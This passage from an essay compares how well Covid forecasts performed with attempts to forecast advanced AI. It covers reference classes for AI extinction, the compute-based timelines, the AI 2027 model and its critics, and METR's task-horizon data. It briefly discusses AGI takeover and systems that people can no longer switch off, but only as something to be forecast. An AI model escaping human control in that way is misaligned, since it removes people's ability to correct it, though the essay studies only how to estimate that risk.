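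Deaths were again easier to forecast than cases. The ensemble's ratio for cases rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, so the ensemble lost most of its advantage over assuming no change. For deaths, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The 95% intervals for deaths stayed well calibrated through all four weeks, but those for cases became increasingly overconfident after the first week. Sherratt and colleagues advise relying more on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks.

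Accuracy also depended on how the models were combined. When Sherratt and colleagues combined all forecasts of deaths one week ahead, the mean had 81% more error than the baseline and the median had 39% less. The mean did badly because one absurd forecast can shift it a long way. The European Hub began with the mean but switched to the median in July 2021, after outlying forecasts had made its intervals extremely wide.

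The European scores make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were, because Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts made around any count that officials later revised by more than 5%, and forecasters working in real time can't know which counts those will be. But the result agrees with the American one, in different countries and with partly different teams, so the ensemble's success is less likely to have been due to chance.

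These evaluations cover 2020 to early 2022 and don't measure the accuracy of the forecasts the CDC publishes now, which are for hospital admissions. None of the evaluations scored admissions forecasts. Cramer and colleagues suspected that admissions would be harder to predict than deaths, but Lopez and colleagues cite forecasts of Covid hospitalisations in France that performed well, and note that these used local case reports as an input.

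### How far ahead forecasters can see

Errors grew quickly with the forecast horizon. In the American evaluation of death forecasts, error was about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their average error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Much of the extra error came from failing to allow for new waves.

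Even so, 19 models had a lower average error than the baseline when forecasting four weeks ahead, compared with only 11 one week ahead. Last week's deaths are a good guide to next week's but become a poor one over a month, so a model has more room to improve on them when forecasting further ahead.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In the worked example of the previous section, suppose two modellers start from the same count, but one puts R0 at 2.5 and the other at 2.0. The first modeller's forecast is 1.6 times the second's after a week, 2.7 times after two weeks and 7.4 times after four. Better data can reduce the disagreement about R0, but any remaining difference will still make the forecasts diverge in this way for as long as the epidemic is growing exponentially.

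Forecasters of cases also have to predict infections that haven't happened yet. One Covid case typically leads to the next in less than a week, as Sherratt and colleagues note. Many of the people who will test positive in three weeks will therefore catch the virus from someone who is not yet infected. A forecast of cases holds only if people keep meeting and getting tested at about the same rate. By contrast, many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected, and a good share of them are already in the case counts, so forecasters of deaths have a clearer early signal than forecasters of cases.

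Governments can also change the rules after a forecast is made. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) attributes some of the error to such changes. New variants have a similar effect, since a modeller working in October 2021 could not have included Omicron.

Finally, Lopez and colleagues found that forecasts were generally worse for small counties than for large ones, and worse for states than for the country. They think chance is a likely reason, since a single large gathering can change a small county's weekly count but hardly affects the national one.

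Cramer and colleagues warn against judging forecasts only by their accuracy at turning points, even though that is when people need them. A model that predicted a dramatic change every week would have been right about every turn, and the evaluation would leave out all the weeks in which it was wrong.

### The charge that forecasting failed

While the Hub was still new, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, secrecy about methods and groupthink, among other things. They also argued that small errors in models with exponential growth unavoidably lead to large errors in the results.

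One of their examples is a warning from Massachusetts General Hospital about reopening businesses in Georgia in late April 2020. They say the model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month, and 896 people died. But in the announcement they quote, the hospital said that even lifting restrictions gradually over the next month "can result in" over 23,000 deaths. That is a scenario projection, and the month seems to be the period for lifting restrictions, not the period in which the deaths would occur. The projection may well have been far too high, but we can't tell from the number of deaths after one month.

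Another of their examples is much stronger. In early May 2020 the New York Times reported an internal government projection that daily US deaths from Covid-19 would rise from about 1,750 to about 3,000 by 1 June. The actual number on that day was 731. The projection gave a specific date and number, and its error was more than twice that of a forecast of no change.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), partly accepted the charge that forecasting had failed but thought it too broad. He recalled that the columnist John Fund had complained that the upper ends of Neil Ferguson's ranges for earlier epidemics were too high, which upper ends generally are. That defence does not apply to the modelling of the 2009 swine flu that Ioannidis and colleagues also cite, which gave a range of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in Britain. The actual number was 457, so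 even the lower end was nearly seven times too high.

Gelman also objected that much of the evidence from Ioannidis and colleagues came from one poor model, built by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME's forecasts of deaths and hospital beds were widely quoted, and Ioannidis and colleagues showed that their uncertainty ranges were unreliable. The later evaluation by Cramer and colleagues partly supports both sides. IHME's model had 21% less error than the baseline, but its 95% intervals contained only 59% of the outcomes. Most other models were better calibrated, although few were as well calibrated as the ensemble.

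Gelman recalled that Ioannidis himself had estimated in April 2020 that Covid would cause fewer than 40,000 deaths in the United States that season, while warning that the data were limited. By 23 June the total was about 116,000, according to Ioannidis's own paper with Cripps and Tanner. A manuscript from later that month admits that his forecasts had failed too.

In an earlier version of their paper, Ioannidis and colleagues described what eight Forecast Hub models predicted on 3 June 2020 for one week about a month later. The central forecasts ranged from 2,419 to 11,190 deaths, and the 95% intervals extended from under 100 to over 16,000. They took this spread as a sign of failure, and anyone who had to choose one of the eight models would have had good reason to worry. About 4,200 people died in the week of 18 to 24 June, which suggests that the highest forecasts were far off.

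Disagreement between models is a weaker objection to an ensemble, which the Hub first submitted that same week and which went on to beat the baseline by 39%. Ioannidis and colleagues couldn't have known this in June 2020. Their charge fits the long-range projections of that spring, and it anticipated the overconfidence that Lopez and colleagues later measured in the case forecasts. As a verdict on combined forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead, it was wrong. (Their dispute with the risk analyst Nassim Taleb about whether to act on worst cases is a separate matter.)

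Both sides could check these claims because the forecasts had numbers and dates. Ioannidis and colleagues could compare the government's forecast of 3,000 daily deaths with the actual 731, and Gelman could fault Ioannidis for his estimate of 40,000. Epidemiological forecasters have the advantage of knowing roughly how often they are wrong, in which direction and at what horizon. The CDC could therefore withdraw its case forecasts while continuing to publish its death forecasts. But this knowledge comes from forecasts made weeks ahead, with only limited evidence from two teams for horizons of up to 20 weeks. It isn't a reason to trust an epidemiologist who predicts the course of a pandemic over several years.

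## Past cases and theories for a technology without precedent

Modellers at the Forecast Hub could measure their errors because they forecast the same quantities in the same places every week. Someone forecasting the effects of an AI system that nobody has built yet has no such record. She can reason from similar past events or from a theory of how the technology works. Both approaches have produced sound estimates for some unprecedented events, but they depend on conditions that AI may not meet.

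### The reference class problem

An event belongs to many classes, and an outcome may have been common in some of them and rare in others. When the frequencies differ, the data don't determine a single probability for the outcome. Defining the class in more detail helps only up to a point, because a class that matches the event in every respect contains only the event itself, which hasn't happened yet, so there is no frequency to measure.

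Suppose a forecaster in mid-January 2020 wanted the probability that the new virus in Wuhan would cause a pandemic. The base rate would be 0 in 2 if they compared it with the earlier new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and 4 in 4 if they compared it with the influenza viruses of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which were also new respiratory viruses. The influenza viruses are a biased sample, since people remember the ones that spread. Epidemiologists estimated how fast the virus was spreading instead of arguing about which comparison was better, and by the end of the month seven teams had ranges for R0 that lay entirely above 1.

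In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one individual probability from estimating many at once. Making many predictions helps a forecaster because she can check them in groups. If the CDC's intervals miss the actual outcome too often in small states or during rising waves, its forecasters can see that and widen them. Someone who gives a probability of human extinction has made one prediction, and there is no group to check it against.

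Calling the probability subjective does not help, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a forecaster's judgement must still be based on past cases or a theory.

### Is AI catastrophe too unlike anything in the past?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class can supply a probability of extinction from AI. Their premise is that past cases are a good guide only if the process that produced them resembles the one that will produce the new event. This is why coin tosses, car accidents and political events come in that order on the spectrum described earlier. Whether AI causes extinction depends mainly on whether people can build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and on whether they would then lose control of it. Nothing in the past involved either process.

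They apply this to three classes others have proposed: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. In their view, none of these is relevant to whether superintelligence is possible or controllable, though past breakthroughs and disasters can teach qualitative lessons.

The weakest step is the inference that past cases can't provide a numerical estimate because none involved superintelligence. People have invented many things that frightened their contemporaries, and none has killed everyone. That record is some evidence of how often such fears come true, though not of how a superintelligent machine would behave. Someone who knows little about the mechanism could reasonably start from a broad class like this one, as long as she admits how weak a guide it is.

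Where an event falls on this spectrum depends on what the forecaster is asked, as epidemics show. A seasonal epidemic belongs near car accidents, because forecasters can have many years of records of the same disease in the same place. A new pathogen is further along the spectrum. Central estimates of R0 in January 2020 differed by a factor of 2.5, far more than the 20% or so by which a car insurer's estimate might vary, although the teams making them agreed that the virus could spread. Nobody could say much about whether people would put up with restrictions for 18 months, and that question belongs with political events.

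Philip Tetlock thinks forecasters can find useful reference classes even for the collapse of the Soviet Union or the Arab Spring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the kind of training he recommends has improved political forecasts. But they argue that these are the most unusual events he considers, and that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past than either of them. His success with politics therefore shows that an event can look unique without being so, but it leaves open whether this is true of extinction from AI.

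Other defenders of such probabilities argue that numbers are useful even without a good reference class, because they force people to be consistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, she could not consistently raise her estimate above one in 10,000, because a 1% chance of a risk higher than that already amounts to more than one in a million. If she says the attack would leave her more worried than that, her original estimate was too low. She would probably not have noticed this if she had only called the risk "very small".

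Numerical forecasts also let readers track how opinion responds to news. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion began. Like transformative technology, the invasion had no obvious reference class, but one good forecast is little evidence that forecasters are well calibrated.

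These replies don't really conflict with the claims of Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely agree that it makes sense to assign probabilities to unique events and describe their own argument as empirical. A probability can be consistent with a person's other beliefs and still be far from the truth, and consistency is not enough to justify government restrictions on people's freedom.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

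The most direct way to test the argument is to look for reference classes and see what they yield. Freitas-Groff did this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. He collected classes that its arrival might belong to and worked out how often each had led to extinction or something comparable. His estimates of the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He calls the work rough and intends the figures as priors, starting points that people should adjust in light of other arguments.

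| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost when a more capable species arises | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Extinction caused by past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Extinction caused by present AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
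| Extinction from other alleged threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and Freitas-Groff gives reasons to distrust every class. Humans wiped out many large animals soon after reaching new lands, but the biological causes of those extinctions may have no parallel in AI. The asteroid record may understate the danger from AGI because asteroids don't pursue goals, or overstate it because the danger from AGI is more speculative.

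Freitas-Groff's estimate from past inventions depends heavily on the choice of reference class. No invention has caused human extinction, so the raw base rate is zero, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. He therefore starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution over possible rates and updates it on the record. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(n + 1). His lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 inventions. His highest, 6.3%, corresponds to about seven, probably because he also sorted the inventions into broad categories. If so, the same history gives a risk ten times as high when he groups the inventions more coarsely.

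The starting distribution matters too. If he had treated every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the formula would have been 1/(n + 2), and 81 harmless inventions would have given 1.2% instead of 0.61%. But no choice of formula can correct for the fact that people compiling such a list will always find zero extinctions, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

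Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results is informative because it shows what a person has to believe to arrive at a high or low figure. Someone who compares AGI to the arrival of humans among other animals should worry much more than someone who compares it to asteroids.

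I think our ignorance is at least as great as Freitas-Groff's range suggests, and may be greater. The CDC's intervals are wide because its past errors were large, and evaluators have checked how often the outcome fell inside them. Freitas-Groff's range is wide because his analogies disagree, and the true risk may not lie between them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that all the analogies are irrelevant, the risk could be well above or below the range.

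The method can still show where people disagree, but the range is too wide to use for choosing a number for policy, since a government would hardly treat a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a risk of 1 in 6 the same way. It is too wide even to decide between the two groups in the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, whose medians of 3% and 0.38% both fall inside it, although those medians are for 2100.

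### How physics can replace past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroid impacts as their example of an extinction risk with a sound probability estimate, even though nobody has recorded an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which they use to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. They extend that relationship to energies nobody has seen. Then they use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

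To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one impact a year exceeds a certain energy and that impacts become eight times rarer with every tenfold increase in energy. An impact with a million times as much energy, enough to cause a catastrophe, is six tenfold steps away. Such impacts happen once every 8⁶ years, or about 262,000 years, so the risk is about 1 in 2,600 per century. If impacts became only seven times rarer at each step, the interval would be about 118,000 years and the risk a bit more than twice as high. A small error in the relationship therefore matters, but the result stays within the same order of magnitude.

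This works because a large asteroid obeys the same physical laws as a small one, and both can be placed on a single scale of energy. A similar estimate for AI would need many small AI disasters, a scale that runs from them to extinction, and a reason to think the same process operates across that whole scale. Freitas-Groff tried something similar, using the frequency of "critical" incidents with AI systems and several statistical distributions to estimate how likely such an incident is to kill eight billion people. He describes the fit as tenuous and poor. One of his averages for this class, 0.139%, is higher than the highest value he lists for it, which is impossible.

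Better incident data might improve the fit without solving the main problem. Most accidents with present systems end when people notice and switch something off. The feared catastrophe involves a system that people can no longer switch off, so the frequency of ordinary accidents may not predict its frequency.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay identified another difference. Scientists can calculate asteroid risk on the assumption that people do nothing, then ask how much deflection would help. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do as they are told, so it's hard to say what "doing nothing" about AI risk would mean. Ferguson and colleagues could at least define an epidemic in which nobody reacted, though they thought it unlikely.

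### Computing power and the brain

Computing power is the part of AI that comes closest to a physical quantity, so some forecasters have used it to build a theory of when advanced AI will arrive. The best-known attempt is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. These forecasters estimate how many computations the human brain performs and assume that an AI with similar abilities would need roughly as many. They use this figure to calculate the computing power needed to develop such a system. They then project how much computing power developers will be able to afford, given their budgets and the price of computation, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is when developers can afford the required amount.

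The blogger Scott Alexander later compared the inputs used by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who wrote a related report, with what had happened. A reader quotes his verdict in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review of a more recent forecast. Both had been close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, which Alexander considers impressive. But they had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%.

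An error of that size soon dominates the forecast. Five years of better algorithms are equivalent to 3.7 times the computing power if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and to 243 times if they improve by 200% a year. Smaller errors in the same direction added to this one, so the forecast dates were too late.

According to Alexander, Cotra's 30% came mainly from one paper, which measured progress on an image-recognition task called AlexNet. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, such as AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. So the theory still had a reference class problem, because Cotra needed a rate for the most advanced AI and took it from a class of problems where progress was slower. She had said this rate was the input she was least sure of.

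Alexander also credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with warning that a model this elaborate might depend on one or two guesses. The warning was right in general, but its main example, the price of hardware, was wrong. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithms only as a secondary example.

Sceptics can take some support from this history, because the model was unreliable. But it doesn't support the view that advanced AI is further away than forecasters think, since correcting the model's largest known error moves the date closer. The assumption that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain is also still untested, and companies can acquire that much computing power without anyone learning whether it was the right amount.

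### The AI 2027 model

The most widely read recent forecast is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. Its main text is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group described the story as its best guess, based on extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback. The authors considered superintelligence in 2027 plausible and published a quantitative model to support that claim, but none of them had 2027 as their median estimate.

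The model estimates when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The simpler of its two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the *task time horizon*. This is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model's starting value was 15 minutes at a success rate of 80%. The forecasters then chose the horizon at which they would expect a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.

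To get from 15 minutes to these thresholds, they assumed that the task time horizon would at first double in 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to the doubling time staying constant and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. They then added a few months for costs to fall and shortened the whole period to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist writing as titotal, examines the accelerating curve. The first doubling on this curve takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Together, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is less than 45 however large n is. The curve therefore reaches an infinite task time horizon after 45 months, before the end of 2029. The table shows the consequences, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the speed-up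 of research.

| Growth in the task time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| From 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| From 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

With the accelerating curve, the forecast date barely depends on how capable AI is today or how capable it has to become. Starting from a system 60 billion times less capable delays the date by only eight months. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from a starting capability of 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most common date was still mid-2026.

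Titotal accepts that a formula with this flaw could be a fair approximation over a short period, but finds little evidence for this one. The forecasters had argued, for instance, that companies now release models sooner after training them. That would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against acceleration, and they withdrew the argument. They also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That may be true, but nobody has measured it, and it doesn't imply a reduction of exactly 10% per doubling.

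The model also fitted the past poorly. When applied to past years, its formula for AI's contribution to research implied that progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools over that period was 3% to 30%. METR's series had only 11 data points, and titotal found two curves that fitted them about equally well. One gave an infinite task time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. With a little leeway to discount data, titotal could draw six defensible curves, on which superhuman coders arrived in under a year, in ten years or never.

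The forecasters preferred their other method, which starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and adds estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and got a date between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation instead used ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then apologised after finding that a table did list the chosen ranges, but still considered the write-up misleading.

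### The authors' defence

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied in a comment under titotal's article. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the errors and promised corrections, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. By then Lifland had revised the model. Its median dates had moved to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but the probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25% to 40%.

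They agreed that more testing against data would be good, but said it wasn't feasible for a model that included every important factor. Leaving out a factor such as AI's effect on research would also be a guess, since it means assuming the effect is zero. They defended the model as the least bad available and challenged critics to build a better one.

Other readers were divided. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the substance of the criticism but says titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* defends imperfect models in general, though its author had set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying the code.

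Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that a simple extrapolation also contains assumptions. But the least bad model may still be unreliable, and readers can decline to rely on any of them. When the data can't rule out curves that give such different dates, forecasters have to use their judgement to choose between them. The resulting probabilities are subjective estimates in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, even though a simulation produced them. Epidemiologists make assumptions too, and Ferguson and colleagues simply assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine. But other researchers had already tested the core of their model, its account of how infection spreads, on many diseases.

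Publishing the code was still valuable. Titotal could find the errors because the forecasters had written down their assumptions, which few people who predict the future of AI do.

### Grading the first year

The story also made checkable predictions for 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities forecast in the story had progressed about 65% as fast as predicted overall, while most of the story's qualitative predictions were on pace.

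The total depends on how they combined the results. They averaged over categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The results for particular predictions varied widely:

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
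| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% task time horizon for coding | A typical path in the model that leads to superhuman coders in March 2027 | 104% of the predicted pace |

The last row needs a caveat because the group had also publicised a graph of the task time horizon that did not match its own model, as titotal had pointed out. Measured against that graph, progress was only 66% as fast as predicted.

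AI had sped up research much less than predicted, mainly because the AI Futures Project had overestimated the effect at the start. In a reply to a reader, the group explained that when the story came out, METR had not yet published its trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The group said it wished it had better estimates of how much AI speeds up research, which matters greatly for how quickly AI could improve itself.

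If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the story's progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. As of October 2026, the AI Futures Project had not published another grading. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expected dates had moved slightly earlier.

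People who make dramatic forecasts rarely grade themselves in public, and 65% of the predicted pace is a respectable result for a story that many readers took for science fiction. But the first year was the easiest to predict, because the rival curves had hardly separated. If both start at 15 minutes, the curve with a constant doubling time reaches 1.6 hours after one year and the accelerating curve reaches 1.9 hours. After three years, the first reaches 64 hours and the second about five working years. A good match in 2025 is therefore evidence that AI was improving quickly, but it is almost no evidence about which curve AI is on, and the claims that would make AI transformative concern the later years.

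### Technologies with long cost records

Some technology forecasts have much better support. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels. For various past dates, they forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. With suitable scaling, the errors for very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the errors from all the technologies to estimate how wrong a forecast for one of them might be.

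Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount each year on average, plus or minus a random shock. In a simple version with independent shocks, forecasts have two sources of error. First, new shocks accumulate, which adds a variance of τσ² over τ years, where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. Second, the forecaster estimates the average fall from only m years of data, and the resulting error grows with every year she extends the trend, adding a variance of τ²σ²/m. The total variance is σ²(τ + τ²/m).

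Suppose the cost of a technology has fallen by 10% a year and σ is 0.15. The central forecast is that in ten years it will be 35% of today's cost. The 95% prediction interval runs from 12% to 102% of today's cost with 30 years of data, and from 7% to about 175% with five. So even 30 years of data leave a small chance that the cost won't fall, and five years leave a considerable chance that it will rise.

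These intervals are wide, but the forecaster can defend their width with evidence from dozens of technologies. *AI 2027* had no similar collection of past task time horizons to show how far such trends usually stray. The history of the brain-based estimates fits this pattern. Cotra and Davidson did well on the price of computation, which has a record going back decades, and badly on algorithms, for which Cotra relied largely on a single task. Long cost records help to predict what a known product will cost, but a forecaster of transformative AI also has to predict what a new one will be able to do.

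## Exponential trends in epidemics and in AI

METR's data on AI task time horizons cover only a few years, a short period compared with the record of solar panel prices. Some people think that is long enough to justify alarm. In early 2020, people who extrapolated from only a few weeks of Covid case data were right.

### The February 2020 analogy

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in September 2025 in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He recalled that politicians and journalists kept treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility when anyone who extended the curve of infections could see it coming. He thought commentators on AI were making the same mistake when they saw that AI systems still got things wrong and concluded that they would never do the work properly, although the idea of AI doing that work at all would have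 seemed like science fiction a few years earlier. Much of his evidence came from METR.

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) brought the analogy to a much wider audience in February 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, asked readers to remember the weeks early in the Covid pandemic when someone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too much time online. He thought AI was at the same stage of something much bigger than Covid. He based this more on his own work than on a growth curve. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it built and tested. He argued that programmers had felt the change first and that lawyers, accountants and doctors would be next, within one to five years according to the people building the systems.

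*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* credits the philosopher William MacAskill with applying the epidemic comparison to economic growth. When news media were reporting that COVID-19 had infected only 300 people outside China, people who thought in exponentials were already predicting millions of infections. Similarly, an economy that AI has barely changed might be only a few years away from a year in which it doubles in size.

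The common argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI's abilities are growing exponentially, as infections were in early 2020.
2. Most people judge an exponential by its present level, so they underestimate where it will soon be.
3. People who dismiss AI are judging it by its present level, so they are repeating the error of 2020.

The second step is sound. With the 3.2-day doubling time from the earlier example, 300 infections become about 200,000 in a month, and few people would guess that without calculating it. *Exponentially counterintuitive*, by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, suggests writing down predictions and comparing them with what happens, because people tend to forget how badly they misjudged the growth.

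People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth gives doubters a reason to check their reasoning, but it doesn't show how long the trend in AI will last or what will happen if it continues. The analogy with early 2020 also relies on a case where the alarm proved justified. Someone who remembered the swine flu of 2009, when the low end of one forecast range for British deaths was nearly seven times the actual number, could have drawn the opposite lesson. And the people who worried in February 2020 had more evidence than a rising curve of cases, since several teams had independently estimated how many others each case infected.

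Shumer's inference from programmers to everyone else is a separate argument. The same kind of inference was safe for Covid, because people in London could catch the virus just as people in Wuhan had. Programming may be a special case, because developers have made AI better at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, explains that this kind of training is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

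### Replies to Shumer

Two of the best-known replies accept that AI is improving very quickly. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) object that opening an essay about AI with a pandemic that killed millions frightens readers and pushes legislators towards restrictions. They work on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, and see AI as a tool that lets anyone with a smartphone build software. They would prefer tax credits for training workers to use AI.

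This is a disagreement about how to respond. Chilson and Frazier describe a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and get him life-saving care. Such cases are good news, but they don't make AI less likely to replace large numbers of office workers.

In *AI Is Not Covid*, technology talk show host John Coogan points out that the number of people who caught Covid followed a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens, because there were only eight billion people to infect. He sees no such limit near for AI because, by his estimate, it accounts for less than 1% of the energy people use.

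The flattening of Covid offers little reassurance, because where a curve levels off matters much more than the fact that it does. The outbreak in the worked example also levels off, but only after infecting 89% of the city.

Coogan's better objection is that AI's effects on society will arrive as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust in between. He expects that patients will still want a human surgeon to hold the knife, and that parents won't hand their children over to a robot teacher. Anyone could catch Covid, but many people work several steps away from software. Whether METR's trend continues for another decade or stops tomorrow would not settle whether he is right.

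### What makes each curve grow

Infections grow exponentially because infected people infect others, and the growth ends because susceptible people run out. The susceptible-infected-recovered model contains both causes.

METR's trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the task time horizon:

log h = c + g × d

Here h is a system's task time horizon, d is its release date, and c and g are constants chosen to fit the data. The only variable on the right-hand side is the release date, which doesn't itself cause the time horizon to grow. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) accept that the growth has been exponential but stress that this is an entirely empirical finding.

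The exponential trend in AI is driven by more computing power, more money and better algorithms. Forecasters know a fair amount about computing power and money but much less about algorithms, as Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress showed. Nobody has an equation that combines all three and yields a constant doubling time.

AI may have begun to resemble an epidemic, in that each generation of systems helps to produce the next by speeding up AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence of this after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not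 the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

The report alarmed people who were already worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all, with AI rapidly improving itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

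The acceleration has other possible explanations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he concedes that the data from public models alone would also fit a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

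Even if AI does speed up AI research, nobody has identified what would slow AI progress the way a shrinking supply of susceptible people slows an epidemic. METR found no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the visit and said it was not confident.

### How METR measures the task time horizon

METR's main set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, typically about four times each, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. METR then gives each AI system six attempts at every task.

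AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve for each system:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

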